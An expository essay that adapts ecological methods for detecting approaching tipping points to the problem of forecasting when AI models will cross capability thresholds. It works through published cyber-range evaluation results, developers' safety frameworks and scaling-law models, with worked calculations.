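With one variable this reduces to $V = -D/\lambda$, which gives the familiar rise in variance as the eigenvalue approaches zero. With $N$ variables, the Jacobian has $N^2$ unknown entries, but the relation gives only $N(N+1)/2$ independent equations. Two species living in six patches of habitat, for example, make 12 variables, with 144 unknowns and 78 equations, so the analyst must find at least 66 more conditions. Some can come from the structure of the system. A predator in one patch doesn't eat prey in another, so the corresponding entry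 is zero.

In simulations the reconstructed eigenvalues agreed well with the true ones, but the first test used series of 200,000 points. Barter and colleagues describe the amount of data as still prohibitive for ecology. Knowing which entries are zero made the problem solvable, but the method still needs a lot of data because the analyst has to estimate covariances from fluctuations. Lade and Gross needed less data because they assumed more, including the shape of some processes, and Barter and colleagues suggest adding the same kind of knowledge to their own method.

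More structure doesn't guarantee an early warning. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* (Singh, Quinn and colleagues, 2018) compared four common ways of updating a model with incoming data as a lake approached a tipping point. Barter and colleagues cite it for the finding that such warnings may be "faint and late".

### When deaths are not proportional to the population

The single-population example shows what a false assumption does to the estimate. Suppose that deaths grow as a power of the population, $M = mX^p$. If crowding spreads disease, $p$ is above 1. If predators can eat only so much, each animal is safer in a larger herd and $p$ is below 1. The true slope of deaths is $pM/X$, but an analyst who assumes proportionality uses $M/X$. The estimated eigenvalue then differs from the true one by

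$$\lambda_{\text{est}} - \lambda = (p-1)\frac{M}{X}$$

The table applies this to the published simulation's birth curve and rising $m$. It uses the resting population and the exact slope of births to isolate the effect of the wrong assumption. In both cases the resting state disappears at about $t = 13.5$.

| Time | True $\lambda$, $p = 0.8$ | Estimated $\lambda$, $p = 0.8$ | True $\lambda$, $p = 1.2$ | Estimated $\lambda$, $p = 1.2$ |
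|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.60 | −4.81 | −6.21 | −4.52 |
| 5 | −3.57 | −5.00 | −5.41 | −3.57 |
| 10 | −2.86 | −4.54 | −3.70 | −1.73 |
| 12 | −2.07 | −3.88 | −2.45 | −0.45 |
| 13.5 (tipping point) | 0 | −1.96 | 0 | +1.96 |

With $p = 1.2$, the warning comes too early. The estimate reaches zero at $t = 12.5$, one time unit before the tipping point, and its upward trend is clear from the start. Most managers would tolerate this mistake.

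With $p = 0.8$ the mistake is dangerous, because the estimate is still −1.96 when the resting state disappears, and a manager who waits for zero gets no warning. The estimate still trends upward, but late. It falls slightly at first, and at $t = 10$, with about three quarters of the time gone, it is only 0.27 above its starting value. In the original example, a 1% error in counting births moves the estimate by about 1.7, which is more than enough to hide such a rise.

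More readings of the same kind would not expose the error. The method lets $m$ take a new value at every reading, so for any $p$, some series of $m$ values fits the population and birth records exactly. The analyst needs a different kind of observation, such as death rates in a dense herd and a sparse one under the same conditions. Lade and colleagues propose testing how well alternative generalized models fit, but in this model $p = 0.8$ and $p = 1.2$ would fit equally well.

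The choice of training examples can build a hidden structural assumption into a machine learning model. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, trained a neural network on time series from nine simulated systems to distinguish abrupt transitions, smooth transitions and no transition. When the random shocks were uncorrelated, the network correctly classified over 99% of new series from the same systems. The researchers then repeated the training eight times, each time leaving out one system and testing the network on it. Accuracy was between 64% and 100% in six of these tests but zero in the other two, a failure that the network's score on familiar systems would not have revealed. Deb and colleagues suspect that in those two cases the remaining training data contained too little about systems that start in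 a low state.

### Warning of a collapse and dating it

Naming the date of a collapse requires extending the eigenvalue's trend to zero, which takes further assumptions about its shape.

In the published single-population simulation, where deaths are proportional to the population, the true eigenvalue is −3.92 at $t = 7.5$ and −2.97 at $t = 10$. A straight line through these two values reaches zero at about $t = 17.8$, but the tipping point is at $t = 12.5$. A manager using the line at $t = 10$ would therefore expect nearly eight more time units instead of two and a half.

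The straight line through $\lambda$ fails because the eigenvalue changes faster as the population nears the fold. Close to a fold, $\lambda$ is proportional to the square root of the distance to the tipping point, so $\lambda^2$ falls almost linearly if the outside condition changes at a steady rate. In this example, $\lambda^2$ is close to $4(12.5 - t)$ near the end. A line through $\lambda^2$ at the same two times reaches zero at $t = 13.3$, an error of less than one time unit.

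Both lines pass through the two points, so they fit the data equally well. The improvement comes from knowing that the transition is a fold. At a Hopf bifurcation, the real part of the eigenvalue usually crosses zero at a steady speed, so the plain straight line would be the better choice. Both calculations also assume that the death rate keeps rising at the same pace, and a worse epidemic would bring the date forward whichever line is used.

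These figures use the true eigenvalues, which a manager wouldn't have. With the generalized model's estimates, −4.26 and −3.48, the plain line gives about $t = 21$ and the squared version gives 15.0. The population starts to fall rapidly only at about $t = 13.5$, so the second date is late but close to the collapse. Lade and Gross noticed something similar in their results, where the trend pointed more towards the last moment when a manager could still save the population than towards the tipping point.

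Climate scientists have had this argument about the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Some models allow it to collapse. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a stand-in for the circulation's strength. They assumed that it is approaching a fold and that the pressure on it grows at a steady rate, the same two assumptions that justify fitting a straight line to $\lambda^2$. Their central estimate for the collapse was 2057, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095.

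Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They questioned the assumptions behind the extrapolation and whether surface temperatures in one region represent the whole circulation. They also pointed out that early temperature records are patchy and that the way researchers fill the gaps can change the apparent stability. Allowing for such uncertainties, they obtained tipping dates from 2050 to 8065.

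A range of six thousand years is useless for planning, and the narrower interval looks better mainly because its calculation assumes the fold, the steady pressure and a reliable temperature record. Even if those assumptions are wrong, the circulation may not be safe. Its stability may still be declining, though the doubts about the temperature record affect that more modest claim too.

### False alarms and missed collapses

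A signal that rises before every collapse is of little use if it also rises in systems that are in no danger. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, propose to measure both missed collapses and false alarms by treating a warning as a choice between two models. One describes a stable system that recovers from shocks at a constant rate. The other describes a system approaching a fold at a steady pace, so its recovery slows along the square-root curve described above. Neither model contains any biology, so both can be used where too little is known to draw a generalized model.

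The analyst fits both models to the record and calculates how much more probable the data are under the deteriorating model. To learn how large a difference can arise by chance, the analyst simulates 500 series from each fitted model and fits both models to every simulated series. This gives one distribution of differences for stable systems and another for deteriorating ones. Any cut-off for raising an alarm has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and lowering the cut-off increases both.

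Boettiger and Hastings applied this to a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and a record of ancient climate from Antarctic ice. They also applied the same procedure to a rising trend in variance.

| Data | Readings | Collapses detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Same: model comparison | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | Same: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
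| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that went off at random in 5% of cases would detect 5% of collapses, and variance did no better for the water fleas or the ice core. Comparing models was much more sensitive at a low false-alarm rate, so a structural assumption made the same readings more informative. But 16 readings were still too few to detect most collapses, and for the simulated population the advantage disappeared when the analyst required a 90% detection rate.

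When collapses are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 populations, of which 50 are heading for collapse, using a test with the same error rates as the model comparison had on the water fleas. It would correctly flag 17 of the 50, along with about 48 of the 950 healthy ones, so roughly three alarms in four would be false. If the agency used variance instead, it would catch two or three of the 50 with the same number of false alarms.

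These rates describe a favourable case, as Boettiger and Hastings acknowledge, because the two fitted models generated the simulated series. The perfect score for the ice core means that the method separated two sets of 500 simulations. If the real climate fitted neither model, the score would be little evidence about it. The water fleas raise the same problem. The experimenters starved them until the population could no longer replace itself, and *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) classifies this as a smooth decline to extinction, with no fold.

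Boettiger and Hastings also simulated a stable population whose autocorrelation rose by chance, with a Kendall's tau of 0.7. The generalized-model eigenvalue in the ostracism simulation had a tau of 0.76. These values aren't directly comparable because they come from different statistics and series of different lengths, but a high tau alone is clearly not enough to show that a transition is approaching. Lade and colleagues would need to run their method on many stable simulations to find out how often it produces a trend that strong.

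### Collapses without a warning

Better statistics cannot help when a system gives no warning before it collapses. A single huge shock can cause such a collapse, and so can chance fluctuations within the system. Lade and Niiranen add that the risk of this kind of collapse grows as a system loses stability.

Some systems never settle into a steady state. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which prey numbers fluctuate chaotically. As predation increases, the variance falls, and then the prey die out. An ecologist watching for rising variance would have concluded that the population was becoming safer. In another model, with three species spread over six patches, slightly more variable weather wipes out the top predator, and neither the variance nor the skew of any population changes beforehand. A generalized model like Lade and Gross's would not help in either case, because it measures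 stability around a steady state.

The signal can also appear in only one part of the system. In a model of juveniles, adults and predators that Boettiger and colleagues discuss, variance and autocorrelation rose before a fold only in the juvenile counts, and only when random shocks hit the juveniles alone. When the same shocks hit all three groups, the signal disappeared. A generalized model might do better here because it estimates the eigenvalue from births, deaths and feeding instead of from the size of the fluctuations, and this case would be a useful test of the method.

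A system can also slow down without collapsing. Boettiger and colleagues give the example of prey that decline smoothly as predation increases. Recovery slows and variance rises, much as they would before a fold, and then both return to normal with no abrupt change. An ecologist who acted on the trend would raise a false alarm. A more precise estimate of the eigenvalue would not prevent this, because the eigenvalue really does move towards zero.

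## What kind of threshold a capability threshold is

A capability threshold exists only because a company or government wrote it down, and they can move it by rewriting the document, whereas a fishery collapses at its tipping point whether or not anyone has calculated it. Boettiger and colleagues call for methods to work out which signal suits an unfamiliar system, because the same sign can mean danger in one system and safety in another. A series of AI models is very unfamiliar in this sense, so each premise of the ecological approach needs checking.

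### Testing the analogy

Generalized modelling starts from a system near a steady state, but successive AI models have no steady state. Each model is a new system, and developers usually release it because it is better than the last.

An analyst could get around this by subtracting a trend from the scores and treating what remains as fluctuations, much as ecologists subtract the slow decline of a stock, but only if something pulls the scores back to the trend. When a developer finds a better way to train models, it keeps using it, so later models tend to stay above the old trend too. The fraction $a$ of each deviation that remains at the next reading is then close to 1, and the eigenvalue is close to zero. Those values would mean that a tipping point was near in a lake or a fishery, but a series of AI models would have them all the time, so they could not be used as a warning.

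Companies that fall behind can copy the leaders, which acts somewhat like a restoring force between them. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. If this catching up weakened, it would show only that the followers were staying behind, not how close the leaders were to a threshold.

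The ecological method also needs an outside condition that changes slowly. In AI, the amount of computing power used in training is one candidate. But a slowly changing condition helps an ecologist only because the stock keeps returning to equilibrium, and a trained model's ability does not drift towards an equilibrium. More computing power goes into the next model and makes that one better, so the useful information is the curve that relates computing power to ability.

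The last premise is a loss of stability. Nothing like the crash of a fish stock has to happen when a model crosses a capability threshold. It may be only slightly better than its predecessor, with the line falling in the middle of a smooth curve. (Abrupt changes do occur inside a single network during training, where the ecological picture may fit better.)

Crossing a capability threshold, like crossing a tipping point, can be hard to undo. AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and run copies that can't be monitored. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so defenders have some time after the closed models acquire a dangerous ability before anyone can download a model that has it. This is a little like the delay between a fishery's tipping point and its collapse.

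The broader idea behind the method still applies to AI. Lade and Gross proposed using available information to reduce the amount of time-series data required, and that idea doesn't depend on the system having a resting state. Which structural assumption would help an AI evaluator depends on what they are trying to predict, which depends partly on how the threshold is worded.

### How developers and regulators word their thresholds

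Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI adds that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

In February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

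A model could cross the threshold on one of the two readings and fall well short on the other. If half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from bigger computers, doubling the researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only 50%. The readings also require different data: a record of many models over several years to measure the pace of capabilities, and a study of a company's staff to measure productivity.

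OpenAI's hacking thresholds describe a level of ability rather than a pace. OpenAI rates a model Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In the 2025 text of the framework, the level below, High, covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models High.

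Neither definition of Critical contains a number, so somebody has to decide which targets count as "hardened" and which strategies count as "novel", then build a test as a proxy for the wording.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes early warning evaluations with a second, lower threshold. This alert threshold is meant to signal that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Setting it requires an assumption about how fast ability can grow between rounds. Suppose an evaluator tests every six months and measures ability as a time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 between tests, so the alert threshold should be 59% of the critical level. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2.4, so the alert threshold should be 41% of the critical level.

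Both doubling times are real estimates for hacking tasks, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI made the first in November 2025 and the second three months later. A company that set its alert in November would have had to lower it by almost a third in February.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sorts risks into tiers. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

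### Three forecasting problems

An evaluator may want to know when a steadily improving ability will reach a set level, whether the next model's score will jump, or whether the rate of progress is changing. Each question needs different structural assumptions and data.

| What the evaluator wants to foresee | Structure that would help | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A steadily rising ability reaches a set level | A common scale for models and tasks, and a growth curve that will continue | Results from several models on tasks that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail |
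| A score jumps between two successive models | Knowledge of the smaller skills that the task requires and how they combine | Results on those skills, or on versions of a model saved during training |
| Progress speeds up or slows down | A precise account of the old trend | Several models from before and after the change, on a scale that keeps its meaning |

For a steadily rising ability, the structure does most of the work. If the time horizon $H$ doubles every $T$ months, it will reach a set level $H^*$ after

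$$T \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H}$$

months. The data only have to supply $H$ and $T$. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at AISI's November rate and 23 months at its February rate. Yet Claude Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

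The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trend, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time and six tasks is a very small sample. But even with a starting point four times as high, the predicted wait at the February rate would have been nearly 14 months.

AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measures how well the existing data determine the curve, but it can't show whether the next model will fall on it, which is the assumption that failed. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction and that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

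Two models above the trend line are also too few to establish that progress has sped up. After Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. If the horizon had jumped once and then gone back to doubling every 4.7 months, six months later it would be 2.4 times as long as just after the jump. If it were now doubling every three months, it would be four times as long. These two cases would be hard to tell apart using a task set with only six long tasks, particularly when the newest models already pass nearly all of them. The same problem affects any threshold that, like Anthropic's, refers to the pace of progress.

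### From no successes to no failures

A jump is the hardest of the three to foresee, and AISI published an example on 1 December 2026. AISI tests hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into or take over by itself. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails every attempt and the two Astra models succeed in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 11 successes out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with another run cut short by an unrelated fault, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

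Luck is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-5.6 Sol also made 12 attempts, then with no successes its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 22% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). GPT-6 Astra's could be as low as 76% on the same basis, which is still far higher.

The conditions made the range easier than a real network. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. According to Thesis9, AISI also cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

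That caution matters because the successful models were slow. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a slower model hits a time or token limit, a difference in speed can look like a difference between always succeeding and never succeeding. The completion counts also don't show the improvement between the two Astra models, since both have a perfect score.

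AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the Zero Energy range to last much longer. AISI had spent five months building it, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it, so there were no earlier scores in which to look for a trend.

The Last Ones, an older range, does have such a series. It simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, with 32 steps in a known order. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, which was allowed more tokens, reached step 22.

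Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A score that counted only full completions would have been zero for every earlier model. The step counts had been rising for 18 months, so an evaluator following them had good reason to expect a completion soon, but not to predict the month.

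The warning was weaker on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the February comparison averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested also could not finish the range, but a later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who tested only once per model release would have missed the change.

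For Zero Energy, the evidence from earlier models is indirect. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for hacking ability, found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 medium and hard short tasks at least once, but only 19 of 197 challenges in a harder set called FrontierCyber. The short tasks left little room for a better model to score higher. On the short tasks that simulate network attacks, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, so an evaluator using only those tasks would have judged the two models nearly equal.

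Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI tested the model on a different target and found that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, which depends on attacks against hardened targets. A forecast that a model will soon be able to attack "hardened targets" could therefore be right or wrong depending on whose test is used.

The clearest advance warning came from testing the new model itself. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluation results were too strong for it to rule out the Critical level. This warning came early enough to help OpenAI prepare safeguards for the release. But the model already existed, so the warning gave little or no lead time if lead time is measured up to when the ability first appears.

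### What a pass-or-fail score can hide

A sceptic might reply that jumps like this come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets through each step of a 32-step range with probability $p$, independently of the others. It finishes the range with probability $p^{32}$ and completes an average of $p(1-p^{32})/(1-p)$ steps before its first failure.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
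|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Between the first row and the last, the model's success rate on each step rises by only nine percentage points, but its chance of finishing the task rises from almost zero to nearly three in four. An evaluator who recorded the average number of steps completed would see the improvement much earlier.

This simple model roughly fits The Last Ones. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a failure rate of 4.7% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to 2.4%. Halving the number of mistakes could therefore have produced what looked like a first success after years of failure. The model predicts about two completions in ten attempts for Opus 4.6 and between four and five for Mythos Preview. AISI saw none for Opus 4.6 and three for Mythos Preview, but with ten attempts each, chance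 could account for the shortfall.

Unequal steps could also explain it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that such a record does not show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or could not keep a long plan going. The forecast depends on which it was, because a missing skill may hold a model back until a successor acquires it, whereas better planning would help at every step. AISI's attempts also stopped when the tokens ran out, which the calculation does not account for.

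The reply works less well for Zero Energy. With the same plausible limits as before, raising the success rate from 22% to 76% requires the failure rate per step to fall by a factor of about 5.5, however many steps there are. (The logarithm of the chance of finishing is roughly minus the number of steps times the failure rate, so the number of steps cancels out.) The failure rate only halved between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and AISI counts Mythos Preview's improvement among the largest it has seen. If the steps were independent and alike, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would be large on any scale.

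They may not have been, because all twelve attempts were at the same network. If breaking in depends on one difficult insight, a model that can reach it will succeed nearly every time, while a slightly weaker one will always fail. AISI's description makes this plausible. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before. Step counts on the older ranges would have been a poor measure of that skill, because those networks contained a planted route for the model to find.

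A network without a planted route also has no fixed list of steps to count. The evaluator has to choose milestones, such as gaining control of a first machine, and decide before the test how each one relates to the threshold. After a jump, evaluators can usually find some measure that rose smoothly before it, but by then it is too late to use that measure as a warning.

Partial scores are also limited because harm may depend on finishing the attack. An attacker who gets halfway into a network may do far less than half the damage, so a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has good reason to look at completed attacks. Partial scores are more useful for forecasting, and an evaluator can get both measures from the same runs.

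## Scaling laws as the structural model: testing fewer AI models

A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's loss or performance and resources such as training compute. The loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token in a text. If the relation holds, a team can test a few AI models and estimate the results of others, including models that nobody has trained yet.

Relying on a scaling law means assuming more than Lade and Gross did. They needed only the slope of each curve near equilibrium. A capability forecast may be about a model with a hundred times the training compute of any tested so far, so the forecaster has to assume the shape of the whole curve.

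### From training compute to a task score

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, because for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software calculates how to adjust that parameter.

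The loss has to be measured. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for it:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{u}{N^{p}} + \frac{v}{D^{q}}$$

$L_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit all five constants to the results of training runs. If a developer splits a compute budget $C$ between parameters and tokens to minimize loss, the avoidable loss, $L - L_0$, is proportional to $C^{-pq/(p+q)}$. With $p = q = 0.3$, for example, the exponent is 0.15, and ten times the compute removes 29% of the avoidable loss.

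Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, not its loss, so the forecaster needs further links.

| Link | Usual form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens to compute | $C \approx 6ND$ | Theory (counting operations) |
| Compute to loss | Power law above a floor | Fitted, then assumed to continue |
| Loss to ability | Equal loss means equal ability | Assumed; supported when the training data are the same |
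| Compute to latent capability | Straight line in $\log C$ for each family of models | Fitted, then assumed to continue |
| Ability to task score | S-shaped curve | Shape assumed, position and steepness fitted |
| Task score to threshold | The test stands in for the real danger | Assumed |

A forecaster can use either the loss or a latent capability, an ability score inferred from results on many benchmarks, as an intermediate variable. Using the loss suits a developer better than an outside evaluator. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their architectures differ. Rival companies use different data, so an evaluator can't use loss to put their models on one curve. The evaluator also doesn't know the compute for many closed models.

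### One curve for many model families

The usual alternative is to fit a separate curve to each family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, such as the three Llama 2 models. But most families have only three to five members. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to pool the families. For a model $m$ in family $f$, they assumed

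$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

Here $S_m$ is a short list of latent capabilities, usually three. In the first equation, $E_m$ is the error rate on the task of interest. Its log-odds, $\sigma^{-1}(E_m) = \ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m}$, are a weighted sum of the capabilities, so the error rate follows an S-shaped curve. In the second equation, each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The third equation relates the same capabilities to the model's error $B_{i,m}$ on each standard benchmark $i$, so the analyst can estimate $S_m$ from benchmark results.

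The model needs fewer observations because the family does not appear in the first and third equations. This assumes that a developer's recipe can affect scores on a task only through the capabilities, much as predators in the food chain could affect plants only through the herbivores. Ruan and colleagues had 21 families, so separate curves with a slope and a constant for each family would require estimating 42 numbers for every new task, whereas the shared curve requires only three weights and a constant. The assumption fails if a developer has trained a model on the test questions, because the model's score then rises without any change in general capability. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for this.

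They checked the third equation on 77 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, using eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They calculated the principal components, which are the combinations of scores that varied most between models. The first component was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three explained about 97% of the variation.

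For the second equation, they report that the first component followed a straight line in log compute within each family, with $R^2$ above 0.9. This support is weaker than the high $R^2$ makes it seem, because with three or four models in a family, almost any steadily rising series comes close to a straight line.

The test of the first equation was more demanding. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of the 30 models above that limit. They included four tasks known for sudden improvement, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the 47 models already had near-perfect scores. The predictions were much more accurate than ones based on compute alone. Ruan and colleagues also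 published their fitted formulas in May 2024. When they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the predictions held up well.

There was less evidence on agents. On two agent benchmarks, the top 10% of models were held out, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but with only two or three of them, that may have been partly luck.

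Ruan and colleagues' method predicts a new model's score on a hard task from its results on standard benchmarks. An evaluator could use it to run eight cheap benchmarks instead of an expensive hacking test, but only once the model exists. Forecasting the score before then requires the second equation, which uses the model's compute and its family's efficiency. A developer can estimate both for its next model if it keeps the same recipe. If it changes the recipe, the new model starts a new family, with no earlier members from which to estimate efficiency.

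### Choosing which models to test

Testing a new task on all 47 models would itself be expensive, so Ruan and colleagues looked for a subset that would give nearly the same curve. They chose the subset $\mathcal{M}$ that minimises

$$\operatorname{Tr}\left(S^{\top}S\,(S_{\mathcal{M}}^{\top}S_{\mathcal{M}})^{-1}\right)$$

where $S$ lists the capabilities of all the models and $S_{\mathcal{M}}$ those of the chosen ones. For a linear fit, this quantity is proportional to the expected squared error of the predictions. Statisticians call the criterion V-optimality. It requires only the capabilities, so a team can choose its models before running any of them on the new task.

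Suppose nine models have capability scores of −4, −3 and so on up to 4, and the team can test only three before fitting a straight line. The trace is 33 if it tests the models at −1, 0 and 1, but 4.9 if it tests those at −4, 0 and 4, so testing the more widely spaced models cuts the average squared error of the fitted line to about one-seventh. Testing the middle three does worse because small errors in measuring them would tilt the line and put it far off at the ends.

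Ruan and colleagues searched every combination of whole model families that fit within the budget. With 12 of the 47 models, about a quarter, they largely reproduced their predictions of how two techniques, step-by-step reasoning and voting among several answers, would improve scores on school mathematics problems. They recommend 10 to 20 models for this kind of study, which is less than half of the full set.

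But the best design for fitting a line is poor at detecting nonlinearity. Three widely spaced models leave only one spare observation, the middle one, to reveal a bend. A team that expects a sudden rise near a threshold should add models there, even though doing so is not optimal under the criterion.

### The best score that compute can buy

After a model has learned to predict text, developers now put a lot of work into post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Two models built on the same base can end up with very different scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how high the best post-trained models score for each amount of pretraining compute. The study used about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others on the same six benchmarks.

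Their boundary is the score that 98% of models with a given compute do not exceed. With $z = \log_{10} C$, they gave it the form

$$q(z) = y_0 + k\,\sigma(a + bz), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad b \ge 0$$

where $y_0$ is the lowest score, $y_0 + k$ the ceiling, and $a$ and $b$ set the position and steepness of the rise. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until about 2% of models remain above.

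Zhang and colleagues preferred this to the highest score because single results can be outliers. One modified Llama model with a billion parameters scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate that case, but they note that isolated high scores can come from overfitting or leaked test questions. Ignoring the top 2% makes sense for planning a training budget. However, the first model to reach a capability threshold may well be among that 2%, so an evaluator using this boundary would have to investigate every model above it.

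Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary lasts by sorting the models on a public leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three covered three months each, up to March 2025. They fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next, three times in all. For each test they calculated the coverage error, which is the share of newer models at or below the curve minus the intended 98%. The error stayed within two percentage points of zero on four of the six benchmarks.

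That result is good but easy to overrate. An error of minus two points means that 4% of the newer models beat the boundary, twice the intended 2%, and the measure ignores how far above it they were. Zhang and colleagues also tested a flat line, which sets the same boundary for all models regardless of compute. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the flat line's coverage error on newer models was 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Knowing the compute helped, but by this measure ignoring it added only 1.4 points of error.

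The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept beating the old boundary on a set of hard competition problems. Instruction following also shifted early on. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable mathematics score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this growth may reflect more training data, since models of the same size can differ in compute. Even so, a regulator who exempted models of that size because early ones could not do mathematics would have been badly wrong.

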